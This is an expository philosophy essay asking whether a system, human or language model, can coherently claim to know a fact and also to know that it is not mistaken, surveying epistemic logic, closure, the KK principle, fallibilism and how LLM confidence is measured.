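# Can a system coherently claim both to know a fact and to know that it is not mistaken?

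## What does a claim to be free of error say?

Epistemic logic is the branch of logic that deals with knowledge and belief. It studies what follows from somebody knowing something, and which combinations of knowing, believing and being wrong are possible. Medieval logicians already worked on such questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) dates the modern subject to a 1951 study by G. H. von Wright and Jaakko Hintikka's 1962 book *Knowledge and Belief*. Philosophers, computer scientists and economists now use epistemic logic.

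Someone who says "I know this, and I am not mistaken" makes a claim about the world and then a claim about herself. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce such sentences too. Whether the two claims are compatible depends on what the second one means, and in ordinary English it can mean several things.

Suppose a system, human or machine, answers 100 factual questions. One of them asks for the capital of Australia, and the system answers "Canberra", which is right. It then says of its answers that it knows them and is not mistaken. Let p stand for "Canberra is the capital of Australia". The system might mean any of these:

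| What the system says | In symbols | What makes it true |
|---|---|---|
| "Canberra is the capital" | p | Canberra is the capital |
| "I know that it is" | Kp | the system knows p |
| "I am not mistaken about it" | ¬(Bp ∧ ¬p) | the system does not believe p while p is false |
| "I could not be mistaken about it" | no standard formula | error about p is impossible for the system |
| "None of my 100 answers is mistaken" | ¬(Bp₁ ∧ ¬p₁) ∧ … ∧ ¬(Bp₁₀₀ ∧ ¬p₁₀₀) | no answer is a false belief |
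| "I am 99% sure of it" | Cr(p) = 0.99 | the system's degree of belief in p is 0.99 |

### Knowledge and belief as sets of possible worlds

Kp means "the system knows that p", and Bp means "the system believes that p". ¬, ∧ and → stand for "not", "and" and "if … then". The system is mistaken about p when it believes p and p is false, written Bp ∧ ¬p.

Knowledge (K) differs from belief (B) in being factive, which means that nobody can know a falsehood (Kp → p). No such principle holds for belief. Any speaker who makes a plain present-tense claim such as "I know that Canberra is the capital" will withdraw it at once on learning that it is not. Everyday speech sometimes seems to break factivity, as in "I knew Hillary Clinton would win the election", an example from *Belief in the Machine* (2024), a study of how language models handle words like "know". But such examples depend on the past tense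 or on a surrounding story.

Hintikka interpreted K and B as statements about possible worlds, or ways things could be. In an example with three worlds, the capital of Australia is Canberra in world C, Sydney in world S, and Melbourne in world M. C is the actual world. The system's information rules out some of these worlds and leaves others open. The system knows p if p is true in every world left open. If its information rules out both S and M, it knows that the capital is Canberra. If its information rules out only M, it knows that the capital is Canberra or Sydney, but not which.

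Factivity follows from this account. The actual world always fits the system's information, so it is always one of the open worlds, and whatever holds in all the open worlds also holds in the actual world.

Belief works the same way, but with the worlds that fit what the system believes, which may not include the actual world. Suppose the system's information still leaves C and S open, but the system is convinced that the answer is Sydney, so only S fits its beliefs. Let q be "Sydney is the capital". The system believes q because q is true in S, but q is false in the actual world, C. So Bq ∧ ¬q holds, and the system is mistaken. Logicians usually add that whoever knows something also believes it (Kp → Bp). This requires every world that fits the system's beliefs to be one that its information leaves open, as S is here.

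These models heavily idealise agents by assuming closure, which means that an agent that knows p, and knows that p implies q, also knows q. The agent therefore knows every logical consequence of what it knows, unlike any student or language model.

### Which claims are stronger

A claim is stronger than another if it entails the other and the other does not entail it. "I know that p" is stronger than p, because of factivity in one direction and because plenty of truths are unknown to any given system in the other. And p is stronger than "I am not mistaken about p". If Canberra is the capital, nobody can believe that falsely. The reverse fails because there is a cheap way to avoid a mistake, which is to have no opinion. A child who has never heard of Australia is not mistaken about its capital. So the order runs

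Kp → p → ¬(Bp ∧ ¬p),

and local error-freedom, not being mistaken about one given proposition, is the weakest of the three.

If a system believes p, then "I am not mistaken about p" is true exactly when p is true. So a sincere speaker who is asked for Australia's capital and answers "Canberra, and I am not mistaken" has told us no more about Australia than one who answers "Canberra".

In conversation, listeners probably hear "I am not mistaken" as the stronger claim "I could not be mistaken", which is a claim to infallibility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Certainty* (2008), when someone knows p without being certain of it, p is true but could have been false. Infallible certainty requires that p could not have been false. "Could not" is hard to define. It has to mean more than that p is necessarily true, because someone who correctly guesses a theorem of arithmetic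 believes a necessary truth without being certain of it. One repair is to require that p have probability 1 given the speaker's grounds for believing it, and that those grounds themselves have probability 1. A system that got "Canberra" from an atlas with one wrong entry in a thousand may well know the capital of Australia, but it is not entitled to say that it could not be wrong.

That verdict assumes fallibilism, the view that one can know something on grounds that do not guarantee its truth. Nearly all contemporary epistemologists call themselves fallibilists, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In *A Cumulative Case Argument for Infallibilism*, Climenhaga defends the opposite view, that a person knows P only if P is certain for them. If Climenhaga is right, anyone who says "I know" already claims the certainty that fallibilists reserve for a stronger statement.

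In this debate, certainty depends on how good the speaker's grounds are. Climenhaga distinguishes this from psychological certainty: "P is certain" describes how well the speaker's grounds support P, while "I am certain that P" describes the speaker's state of mind. "I am 99% sure" is also psychological, since it reports a credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, suggest reading "I am quite sure that p" as "p and I am quite sure of it", where the second half only describes the speaker's own state.

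That comment alone entails nothing about Australia, because someone can have a credence of 0.99 in a falsehood. A high credence in a truth does not always amount to knowledge either. In a lottery with a million tickets and one winner, anyone can be more than 99.9% sure that a given ticket will lose, yet most people hesitate to say they know it before the draw. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* traces this puzzle back to Gilbert Harman in 1968. A single answer also cannot show whether 99% was the right figure. That requires checking calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, over many answers. Of the answers given with 99% confidence, 99% should be right.

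If all 100 of a system's answers are free of error, then each one is, but one correct answer does not guarantee that the rest are correct. Getting all 100 right does not require knowledge, since a very lucky guesser could do it. If the system does know every one of its answers, then none is mistaken, because knowledge is factive, meaning that only truths can be known. But a well-calibrated system that is 99% sure of each answer will get about one in a hundred wrong on average, and it is hard to see how such a system could also claim that it got none wrong.

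### Three senses of "coherent"

Whether that announcement is incoherent depends on what the word means, and philosophers use it for at least three things.

The most basic requirement for coherence is consistency, which means that the claims can all be true together. "Canberra is Australia's capital and Sydney is Australia's capital" is inconsistent if a country has only one capital. "I know that p, and I am not mistaken about p" is clearly consistent.

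Some claims are consistent but absurd to assert. The philosopher G. E. Moore's example was a man who says that he went to the pictures last Tuesday but doesn't believe that he did. Both halves could be true, and anyone else could say the same about him without oddity, but he cannot sensibly say it about himself in the present tense. The formula for being mistaken has the same form. "I believe that Sydney is the capital, and it isn't" may describe the speaker accurately, but a speaker who accepted the second half would drop the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a person's own specific errors "blindspots" for that person, meaning consistent propositions that others can rationally believe but that person cannot. This is another reason why a listener learns so little from "I am not mistaken about p", which denies something that no speaker could sensibly affirm.

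The third sense concerns credences, which are coherent if they obey the laws of probability. Credences in a set of exclusive possibilities that cover every case must not be negative and must add up to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* presents the usual argument for this rule, which uses bets. Suppose a system has credence 0.75 that Canberra is the capital of Australia and 0.30 that it is not, and treats its credences as fair prices. It will pay $75 for a bet that returns $100 if Canberra is the capital, and $30 for a bet that returns $100 if it isn't. Exactly one bet will win, so the system pays $105, collects $100 and loses $5 either way. Some philosophers find this argument unsatisfying because losing money is a practical failing and the rule is supposed to be about good reasoning. They argue instead that for any incoherent set of credences, some other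 set would be closer to the truth however things turned out.

A coherent claim can still be false. If the system that is convinced of Sydney has credence 0.99 in q and 0.01 in ¬q, its credences add up to 1. In the only world that fits its beliefs, Sydney is the capital, so it also believes that it is not mistaken. It can say "I know that it's Sydney, and I am not mistaken" and pass all three tests, although both halves are false. A coherent claim can also lack grounds. A system that drew "Canberra" out of a hat and then says "I know it" does not contradict itself and is right about the capital, but it has no warrant for claiming to know.

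### How a language model answers, and where its certainty might show

A language model works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that might come next, given the tokens so far. A sampling procedure picks one and adds it to the text, and this repeats until the answer is complete. Developers first train the model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. They then usually train it further, often with human ratings, to give answers that people find helpful and true.

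Nothing in this process is labelled "belief", so "believes" and "knows" have working definitions for now. A model believes an answer if it gives that answer and keeps to it, and knows the answer if it is also right and not just by luck. Whether models have beliefs in any fuller sense is a question for later.

Researchers look for a model's certainty in three places, one of which is its token probabilities. These are simple to use with multiple-choice questions. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, rescale the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D to add up to 1 and take the largest as the model's confidence. Free answers are harder because the same answer can be worded in different ways. "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" mean the same thing, but the probability of each string reflects the choice of wording as well as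 doubt about the fact. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes this problem.

There is also a gap in principle between these numbers and credences. A token probability measures how likely a piece of text is to come next, whereas a credence attaches to a proposition. To bridge the gap, Hofweber and colleagues propose asking the model "Is it the case that p?" and comparing the total probability of all the ways of assenting, as(p), with that of all the ways of dissenting, ds(p):

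cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

If 0.72 of the probability goes to variants of "yes", 0.08 to variants of "no", and the rest to evasions, the model's credence in p is 0.72/0.80, or 0.9. The definition leaves out replies such as "I am quite sure that p" so that we can still ask whether the model's stated confidence matches its credence. It also assumes that the model answers honestly.

Agreement between repeated answers is another possible sign. Terranova and colleagues ask a model the same question ten times and take the share of the most common answer as its confidence, so if seven of the ten answers are Canberra, the confidence is 0.7. With free text, one must first decide which answers agree. A method by Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues groups two answers together if each entails the other, then measures how widely the answers spread over the groups. The measure of spread is entropy, −Σ P(y)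 log P(y) over the possible answers y, which is zero when one answer has all the probability. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives entropy as the starting point for methods that rely on sampling.

Stated confidence is the certainty that the model expresses in its text, either as a number, such as "99%", or as a hedge, such as "probably". Hedges are imprecise even for people. When Terranova and colleagues asked English-speaking annotators to mark the lowest and highest confidence that a hedged answer seemed to express, the two marks were about 23 percentage points apart on average. A number looks more exact, but a model produces "99%" token by token, just as it produces "Canberra", and the number need not match the model's token probabilities or how consistently it gives the same answer.

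## Does knowing a fact entail knowing that you are not mistaken about it?

In standard epistemic logic it does, and the proof takes three lines. Let p again be "Canberra is the capital of Australia".

1. p → ¬(Bp ∧ ¬p). If Canberra is the capital, the system does not believe this falsely. This is a tautology, true whatever p and Bp stand for.
2. K(p → ¬(Bp ∧ ¬p)). The system knows line 1, because standard epistemic logic has a rule, necessitation, by which the agent knows every theorem.
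3. Kp → K¬(Bp ∧ ¬p). By closure, a system that knows p, and knows that p implies that it is not mistaken about p, knows that it is not mistaken about p.

The possible-worlds model of knowledge gives the same result. If the system knows p, then p is true in every world that its information leaves open. A belief that p cannot be false in a world where p is true, so the system's information rules out every world in which it is mistaken about p.

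The proof uses no introspection, so the system does not have to know what it believes or knows. "I know that I know that Canberra is the capital" (KKp) does need positive introspection, also called the KK principle, which is that if you know p, you know that you know p. Each open world has open worlds of its own, the ones that the system's information would leave open if that world were actual. For the system to know that it is not mistaken, p only has to be true in the worlds open from the actual one. KKp also requires p to be true in all the worlds open from those. Kp guarantees this only if openness is transitive, meaning that any world open from an open world is already open from the actual one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the general theorem that the KK principle holds exactly where openness is transitive.

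Knowing that you are not mistaken is easy because "I am not mistaken" is a weak claim. In *Logics of False Belief and Radical Ignorance*, Fan (2024) studies a formal language whose only special operator means "the agent is wrong about". If one system believes p, another has no opinion on p, and neither is wrong about anything, then no sentence of that language is true of one system and false of the other.

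Necessitation and closure are idealisations, as Hintikka recognised. *Iterated Knowledge*, a book manuscript about knowing that one knows, uses the more realistic principle that if you know some premises and competently deduce a conclusion from them while still knowing the premises, you know the conclusion. On this principle, someone who knows that Canberra is the capital will know that she is not mistaken about it once she thinks of the question and draws the inference. But if dogs have no concept of a mistake, a dog that knows there is food in its bowl will not know that it is not mistaken about that.

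The same three-line proof works for belief, with B in place of K, so the system convinced of Sydney also believes that it is not mistaken. In KD45, the standard logic of idealised belief, beliefs are consistent, closed under implication and fully open to introspection. An agent in KD45 believes that it is not mistaken even about propositions on which it has no opinion. The proof therefore establishes what follows if a system knows p, but the system cannot use it to find out whether it knows p.

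### "I believe it, and it is false"

Nobody with consistent beliefs can know that a particular belief of theirs is false. Suppose the system knows Bp ∧ ¬p, "I believe that Canberra is the capital, and it isn't". Then it knows both halves. Knowing something involves believing it, so the system believes ¬p. Only truths can be known, so if the system knows that it believes p, it does believe p. It therefore believes both p and ¬p.

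Merely believing Bp ∧ ¬p is harder to rule out, because belief is not factive. A man may think he believes his team can win when he actually gave up on them weeks ago. If he also thinks they can't win, he believes "I believe they can win, and they can't", and his beliefs are consistent. KD45 rules this case out because its agents are never wrong about their own beliefs. In that logic, anyone who believes that they believe p does believe p, so the man would believe both that his team can win and that it can't.

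Moore's sentence about the pictures has the form p ∧ ¬Bp, where the speaker fails to believe something true, whereas in Bp ∧ ¬p the speaker believes something false. In *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, Yamada (2026) calls a formula *unbelievable* if no model contains an agent who believes it, and *unknowable* if no model contains an agent who believes it while it is true. Moore's sentence is unknowable without any assumption about introspection, but assuming only that the agent's beliefs are consistent does not make it unbelievable. Yamada's counterexample has two worlds, with p true in only one of them, and in each world the agent takes the other to be actual. Where p is false, this agent wrongly believes "p, and I don't believe p". In KD45, a formula is unbelievable exactly when it is unknowable.

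Yamada also proves that a formula φ is unknowable exactly when it is equivalent to φ ∧ ¬Bφ, its own Moore sentence. Applied to "I am mistaken about p", the theorem implies that whoever is mistaken about p does not believe that they are. This is why introspection is a poor way to find false beliefs. A system that checks its beliefs and finds none it takes to be false has learned nothing about how many are false, since it would have found none whether or not any were false.

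### Why a mistaken agent can believe that it knows

In the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's logic of knowledge and belief, anyone who has a false belief about the world also falsely believes that they know it. This is because of the axiom of *strong belief*, Bp → BKp, under which whoever believes p believes that they know p. The logic also assumes that knowledge is factive and implies belief, that beliefs are consistent, and that agents know what they believe and what they don't. *Knowledge, Belief, Normality, and Introspection*, a study of this logic, explains the last assumption on the grounds that belief is a state of the agent's own mind, whereas knowledge depends on truth, to which the agent has no direct access.

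Let q be "Sydney is the capital", and take the system that is convinced of it.

1. Bq ∧ ¬q. The system believes q, and q is false.
2. BKq. By strong belief, it believes that it knows q.
3. ¬Kq. By factivity, it does not know q.
4. ¬K¬Kq. It does not know that it does not know q. If it did, it would believe that it does not know q while also believing that it does, and its beliefs are consistent.

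So the system will sincerely say "I know that it's Sydney", and nothing it knows contradicts this. In Stalnaker's logic, Bp ↔ ¬K¬Kp is a theorem, which means that you believe p exactly when, for all you know, you know p.

Some logics of knowledge add *negative introspection*, ¬Kp → K¬Kp, which means that if you don't know something, you know that you don't. The resulting logic, S5, suits the perfectly rational agents of game theory and parts of computer science. Added to Stalnaker's axioms, negative introspection would make mistakes impossible. Line 3 would imply K¬Kq, which contradicts line 4. Both lines follow from line 1, so line 1 could never be true. Belief and knowledge would become the same thing, as Kraus and Lehmann pointed out in 1986, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

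Dropping strong belief prevents the collapse but leaves an odd result, which Voorbraak published in 1993. If agents have negative introspection for knowledge and consistent beliefs, and believe whatever they know, then BKp → Kp. This means they can never wrongly believe that they know something, even though they can have other false beliefs. People do make this mistake, for example when they are sure of a wrong answer in a quiz.

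Negative introspection fails in the following example. A system reads in an atlas that Sydney is the capital of Australia. In world S, the atlas is reliable and Sydney is the capital, so the system knows that it is. In world C, the actual one, Canberra is the capital and the atlas has a misprint. The system in C cannot rule out S, but the system in S can rule out C, because it knows that the capital is Sydney. S5 requires that if the system in C cannot rule out S, the system in S cannot rule out C, so a reader of the reliable atlas would know no more than a reader of the misprinted one.

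Strong belief does not fit every ordinary use of "believe". Someone can believe that it will rain tomorrow, and be willing to bet on it at modest odds, without believing that he knows it will. The axiom describes something closer to conviction, although *Knowledge, Belief, Normality, and Introspection* concludes that even these axioms are too weak to make Stalnaker's belief the same as certainty. Stalnaker also provisionally accepts the KK principle, but none of the four lines uses it, and the paper proves that the logic of belief is still exactly KD45 without it.

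### Dretske, Nozick and the denial of closure

The three-line proof depends on closure, which Fred Dretske and Robert Nozick rejected. Holliday (2012), in *Knowing What Follows*, illustrates the problem with a medical student who correctly diagnoses a common condition, c. Her lab tests have ruled out the other common condition with the same symptoms, but not x, an extremely rare disease that produces the same results on these tests as c. The student knows that people with x are immune to c. Her professor judges that she knows the patient has c. If so, closure implies that she also knows the patient does not have x, although she has run no test that could detect it.

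Dretske answered that she knows the patient has c but does not know that the patient lacks x. On his account, knowing something requires ruling out the relevant alternatives to it, and these vary with the proposition. Disease x is too remote to matter for "the patient has c", but one must rule it out to know "the patient does not have x". He thought closure would fail even for perfect logicians, not just for real people who overlook consequences.

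Nozick proposed a test for knowledge that bears directly on the claim "I am not mistaken". You know p only if your belief is *sensitive*, meaning that you would not have believed p if p had been false. Suppose the system read on an Australian government website that Canberra is the capital. If Melbourne had been the capital, the site would have listed Melbourne and the system would have believed that instead, so its belief about Canberra passes the test.

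The system's belief that it is not mistaken about Canberra fails the test. If that belief had been false, the system would have believed Canberra to be the capital when it wasn't, and it would still have believed that it was not mistaken. Holliday gives the general result that if knowledge requires sensitivity, and the agent would believe p falsely in some possible situation, then the agent cannot know that it is not mistaken about p, even when it does know p.

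That is a counterexample to the proof if sensitivity is necessary for knowledge. There are good reasons to doubt that it is, and one comes from a result Holliday credits to Kelly Becker. On the simplest sensitivity theory, a system that knows p, and believes that it believes p, also knows "I believe p, and p is true". So it can know that it has a true belief about Canberra without being able to know that it does not have a false one. It is hard to see what concept of knowledge would work like that.

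Another reason is that the failures of closure spread beyond the few inferences to far-fetched conclusions that Dretske wanted to block. Saul Kripke gave many counterexamples to Nozick's theory, and Holliday shows how general the problem is. On sensitivity theories, one can know "p and q" without knowing p, even though Dretske had no objection to inferring p from "p and q". One can even know "p, and I don't know p", which is an especially bad result.

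A rival condition, *safety*, has the opposite result for "I am not mistaken". A belief is safe if the agent could not easily have held it falsely. If the belief in p is safe, the agent is not mistaken about p in any nearby situation, so the belief "I am not mistaken about p" is true in all those situations and is also safe. Closure fails in some cases under safety theories too (in Holliday's models, an agent can know "p and q" without knowing p), but the conclusion of the three-line proof still holds.

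Holliday's own proposal keeps closure for inferences from one premise but gives it up for inferences from several. The student used two premises she had learned about the world, that the patient has c and that x confers immunity to c. The three-line proof uses only p and a tautology, so the proposal still allows it.

Those who keep closure must accept that a system can come to know that it made no error without checking anything, which critics call easy knowledge. Nozick's test explains why this seems implausible, because the system would believe "I am not mistaken" whether or not it was. But a belief can be knowledge without adding any evidence, and this one has whatever support p already had.

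### Three layers of knowledge without a fourth

The KK principle is harder to defend than closure, mainly because of Timothy Williamson's argument about inexact knowledge. Suppose that the system looks briefly at a photograph of a crowd of 80 people. It cannot count them at a glance, and its estimates have a margin of error of 5. Let p now be "the number is under 100".

Williamson holds that knowledge needs a margin for error. If p were false in a case the system could not tell apart from the actual one, the system would be right partly by luck. In *Reliability, Margin for Error and Self-Knowledge*, Egré (2006) sets out the corresponding model, in which an agent knows something in a given world if and only if it is true in every world within a fixed distance. Here the worlds are the possible numbers of people and the distance is 5. The system knows p if p would still be true with 5 more people,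 so Kp holds for up to 94 people. It knows that it knows p if Kp would still hold with 5 more people, and so on.

| Claim | Holds when the number is | With 80 people |
|---|---|---|
| p | 99 or less | true |
| Kp | 94 or less | true |
| KKp | 89 or less | true |
| KKKp | 84 or less | true |
| KKKKp | 79 or less | false |

The system has three layers of knowledge but lacks the fourth. For all it knows, there are 85 people. If there were 85, then for all it knew there could be 90. Likewise, if there were 90 there could be 95, and if there were 95 there could be 100, in which case p is false. With 94 people, the system would have only one layer, so it would know p without knowing that it knew p. It would still know that it was not mistaken about p, since that follows from Kp.

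This model assumes the margin, so a defender of KK can reject it. Williamson therefore also argues from premises a defender might accept. Suppose the system has reflected on its eyesight and knows its own margin. It knows that if it knows the number is not n, then the number is not n − 5 either. Suppose also that it knows the number is not 100.

1. By KK, it knows that it knows the number is not 100.
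2. It knows its margin, so by closure it knows that the number is not 95.
3. The same reasoning, starting from 95, gives it knowledge that the number is not 90, then not 85, then not 80.

But the number is 80, and nobody can know a falsehood, so at least one of the argument's assumptions must be false. Williamson rejects KK. Rejecting closure would also block the argument, but we would then lose the three-line proof, which depends on closure.

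Egré, building on earlier work with Jérôme Dokic, keeps both principles and separates two kinds of knowledge. The system *sees* that the number is not 100, then works out by reflecting on its eyesight that the number is not 95. The premise about the margin applies only to what the system sees, and it does not see that the number is not 95, so the reasoning stops after one round. Knowledge gained by reflection can then obey KK. The weak point is the assumption that reflection has no margin of its own, since Williamson holds that we have a limited ability to discriminate even among our own sensations.

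Cohen (2021), in *Dynamic Introspection*, argues that Williamson's premises conflate what the agent knows before looking with what it knows afterwards. Knowledge from an inexact look has a margin for error, but other knowledge need not have one. In Cohen's example, Ann sees an unmarked clock from a distance at 12:17, with a margin of one minute. If a truthful oracle tells her that it is not between 12:00 and 12:16, she knows with no margin for error that it is not 12:16.

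On Cohen's view, inexact observation refutes the principle that if an accurate experience would give you knowledge, you know in advance that it would. Someone with reliable eyes can learn by looking that there is a tree in front of him without first knowing that his eyes are reliable. Once he has looked, he may still know that he knows about the tree. Cohen's reply seems the better of the two because it explains why the premise about the margin looked so plausible, namely that everyone imagines an agent who has only looked.

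Ordinary speech also supports KK. "It's raining, but I don't know whether I know that it's raining" sounds wrong, and adding more layers doesn't help. Complexity doesn't explain this, because "It's raining, but Mary doesn't know whether John knows whether Mary knows that it's raining" is just as complicated and makes sense. The philosopher Daniel Greco asks us to suppose that Jane knows that she knows that she knows when the film starts, and then asks whether she also has the next layer of knowledge. Without a philosophical theory, it is hard to say what this question means. The system with the photograph is in exactly the position we supposed Jane to be in.

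Other cases count against KK. A nervous examinee who has forgotten her history lessons can reliably give the year of Queen Elizabeth's death but thinks she is guessing. She seems to know the date without knowing that she knows it. Greco replies that her mind is fragmented, and that one part knows the date, knows that it knows it, and so on, while another part does not know the date at all. *Iterated Knowledge* objects that this does not explain why asking whether she knows that she knows the date should always bring up the ignorant part, since if KK is true, that is the same question as whether she knows it.

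In one of several compromises the book proposes, you can know something without knowing that you know it, but if you do know that you know it, you have every further layer of knowledge too. This allows for the examinee but rules out having three layers without a fourth. The book also argues that you may assert something only if you have every layer of knowledge of it. If both this and Williamson's model are right, the system may not even assert that there are fewer than 100 people in the photograph. The book takes this as a reason to reject the fixed margin. It could equally be a reason to require less for assertion, since a speaker who knows that there are fewer than 100 people seems entitled to say so.

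## Can you know a fact and still say that you might be mistaken?

Suppose the system says, "I know there are fewer than 100 people in the photograph, but there might be 100 or more." Philosophers call a sentence of the form "I know that p, but it might be that not-p" a *concessive knowledge attribution*, because the speaker claims knowledge but concedes that she could be wrong. Fallibilism holds that people can know something on grounds that don't rule out its being false, so it seems to imply that such sentences are often true. Yet they sound contradictory to many people.

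In *Elusive Knowledge* (1996), David Lewis thought the sentence "He knows, yet he has not eliminated all possibilities of error" sounded plainly wrong, which suggests that knowledge has to be infallible. But people can almost never eliminate every possibility of error, since a hallucination could give someone exactly the experiences she is having now. If knowledge has to be infallible, we know next to nothing, which Lewis found absurd. He preferred fallibilism to scepticism if he had to choose, but he hoped to avoid both.

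### What "might" could mean

On the most common definition, "it might be that not-p" means that not-p is compatible with everything the speaker knows. The concessive sentence "I know that p, but it might be that not-p" is then a contradiction of the form Kp ∧ ¬Kp, because a speaker does not know p if everything she knows is compatible with not-p.

Other definitions remove the contradiction:

| "There might be 100 or more" means | Can the speaker also know that there are fewer? |
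|---|---|
| "For all I know, there are 100 or more" | No |
| "My evidence does not entail that there are fewer" | Yes, if fallibilism is true |
| "My credence that there are fewer is below 1" | Yes, if knowing does not require complete confidence |
| "I sometimes get this kind of thing wrong" | Yes |

The last of these is about a general capacity for error. *Epistemic Fallibilism* similarly describes the mildest kind of fallibilism as the admission that humans are fallible. Someone can admit that she is fallible without doubting the photograph.

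It is easy to define a sense of "might" that makes "I know this, but I might be mistaken" consistent. But if people use the word in that sense, it is hard to explain why the sentence still sounds so bad.

### False, or true but misleading?

Jason Stanley holds that sentences like "I know that p, but it might be that not-p" are nearly always false, but that this is compatible with fallibilism. On his view, fallibilists claim only that people can know things their evidence does not entail, and "it might be that not-p" does not mean that the evidence fails to entail p. Davis (2023) similarly argues in *Epistemic Possibility, Concessive Knowledge Attributions, and Fallibilism* that these sentences are contradictory because of what they mean, and that whatever we know is certain for us, but our basis for knowing it need not entail it.

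If "It might be Sydney" is false whenever the speaker knows that the capital is Canberra, then someone who knows this from an atlas with one wrong entry in a thousand can truly say "It can't be Sydney". That seems to be a stronger claim than she can justify from the atlas.

Dougherty and Rysiew, in *Clarity about Concessive Knowledge Attributions*, take the opposite view. They hold that not-p is possible for a speaker if its probability on her evidence is above zero. Since people know many things that their evidence does not make completely certain, concessive sentences are often true. These sentences sound wrong because people rarely mention negligible possibilities, so listeners infer that a speaker who says she might be mistaken has a particular reason for doubt. She then seems to be claiming knowledge and withdrawing the claim at the same time.

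If that is right, the oddity should disappear when the speaker has some other reason to mention the possibility. Dougherty and Rysiew think it sometimes does. A football fan might say "I know they're going to lose, but I'll carry on watching just in case" without seeming to contradict himself.

Stoutenburg, in *Concessive Knowledge Attributions Cannot Be Explained Pragmatically*, applies a standard test for pragmatic explanations. A speaker can normally cancel something she has merely suggested. If she says "I don't like Zeke", she suggests that she dislikes him, but she can add that she has no feelings about him. But if she says she knows that her car is outside the library, but that a thief might have taken it by now, adding "and I really do know that it is still there" makes the statement sound worse. Stoutenburg concludes that such sentences are real contradictions and that, by our ordinary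 standards, knowing something requires eliminating the possibility that it is false.

Jessica Brown, who defends fallibilism at length in her 2018 book, offers another explanation of this kind. She suggests that people use "know" to signal that listeners can ignore very unlikely errors for practical purposes. In her example, Alice says she knows that Charlie will be on time for the theatre, and Belinda replies that aliens may have abducted him. Alice can admit that she cannot rule this out and still claim to know. Stoutenburg replies that Alice probably does not regard alien abduction as a real possibility, so she concedes nothing. If she said, and meant, that Charlie's bookie might have kidnapped him, this would again clash with her claim to know that he will be on time.

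The cancellation test seems the better of Stoutenburg's two arguments. A fallibilist can say that abduction by aliens is a real possibility that is too unlikely to matter, which is Brown's point. But her explanation works best for far-fetched errors, and less well for ordinary ones such as being wrong about where your car is because it has been stolen.

### Lewis on the possibilities we ignore

Lewis's own solution is that the standard for applying the word "know" changes between conversations, a view called *contextualism*. He defines knowledge as infallible but adds an exception. You know p if your evidence eliminates every possibility in which p is false, except those that we, the people discussing your knowledge, are properly ignoring. Your evidence fails to eliminate a possibility if your experience and memory would be exactly the same in it.

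Most of Lewis's paper consists of rules about what people may ignore. They may never ignore the possibility that is actually the case, which is why nobody can know a falsehood. They may usually ignore the possibility that perception, memory or testimony has failed, because all three are fairly reliable. If people may not ignore one possibility, they may not ignore another that saliently resembles it. This rule explains the lottery puzzle. The possibility that one ticket will win resembles the possibility that any other will, and one ticket actually will win, so no ticket holder may ignore the possibility that theirs will.

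The most important rule here is that people are not ignoring a possibility if they are paying attention to it. Suppose two people are looking at the photograph and neither has thought of digital editing. One of them can truly say "I know there are fewer than 100 people in it". If she adds "but someone might have edited out a few dozen", her evidence now has to rule out editing. It doesn't, so her claim to know is no longer true by the standards of the new conversation. Each half of her sentence could be true in its own setting, but the two halves cannot be true together.

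Lewis's view also explains why sceptical arguments are persuasive in a seminar but easy to forget afterwards. But it lets anyone undermine knowledge just by mentioning a far-fetched error. Lewis expected fallibilists to object that the exception should cover every possibility that we *could* properly have ignored, whether or not somebody has brought it up. He called the result a standoff, because he was trying to explain why scepticism seems irresistible, and people who never find it so need no explanation. *Lewis on fallible knowledge* (2005) argues that his view is a form of fallibilism after all. The view certainly allows people to know things when their evidence doesn't rule out every possibility of error.

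### "I think I know, but I might be wrong"

Worsnip (2015), in *Possibly False Knowledge*, noticed that "I know that it is 6pm, but my clock could be broken, so it might not be" sounds bad, but sounds fine if "I know" is changed to "I *think* I know". If "it might not be" implied "I don't know that it is", the speaker of the changed sentence would be saying "I think I know that it is 6pm, but I don't know that it is", which is a Moorean absurdity. The changed sentence doesn't sound like one.

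Worsnip also points out that "It's 6pm, but it might not be" sounds just as bad as the version with "know". Nobody concludes from this that whatever might be false is false, so it is risky to conclude from the oddity of the version with "know" that whatever might be false is unknown.

Worsnip's explanation covers both sentences. "Might" and "possible" range over a set of worlds, and an assertion is a proposal to shrink that set. Someone who says "It's 6pm" removes the worlds in which it isn't, so "it might not be" is false when she adds it. Saying "I know that it's 6pm" removes the same worlds, because only truths can be known. Saying "I think I know" leaves some of those worlds in. Worsnip compares "This table is flat" and "This table has little kinks in its surface". A speaker could truly say either one, but mentioning the kinks raises the standard for flatness and makes the claim that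 the table is flat false.

He concludes that a person can know p even when she can truly say that p might be false. The evidence from "I think I know" is good, but a defender of the usual definition could reply that the speaker may be unsure whether she knows the time, and that "it might not be" means only that she does not know that she knows it. If the KK principle fails, she can know the time without knowing that she knows it. But this reply requires giving up the simple definition of "might" that made the concessive sentence a contradiction.

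Davis rejects both Worsnip's explanation and the one from Dougherty and Rysiew. According to Davis, "It's 6pm, but it might not be" breaks a rule about when people may assert things, whereas the concessive sentence, which uses "know", contradicts itself.

### The return of infallibilism

Infallibilists have the simplest explanation of why it sounds contradictory to say that you know a fact but might be mistaken: knowledge excludes the possibility of error. In 1988 the philosopher Stewart Cohen wrote that epistemologists almost universally accepted fallibilism, the opposing view. McGlynn (2019), in *Fallibilism*, a review of Brown's book, observes that the situation was very different thirty years later.

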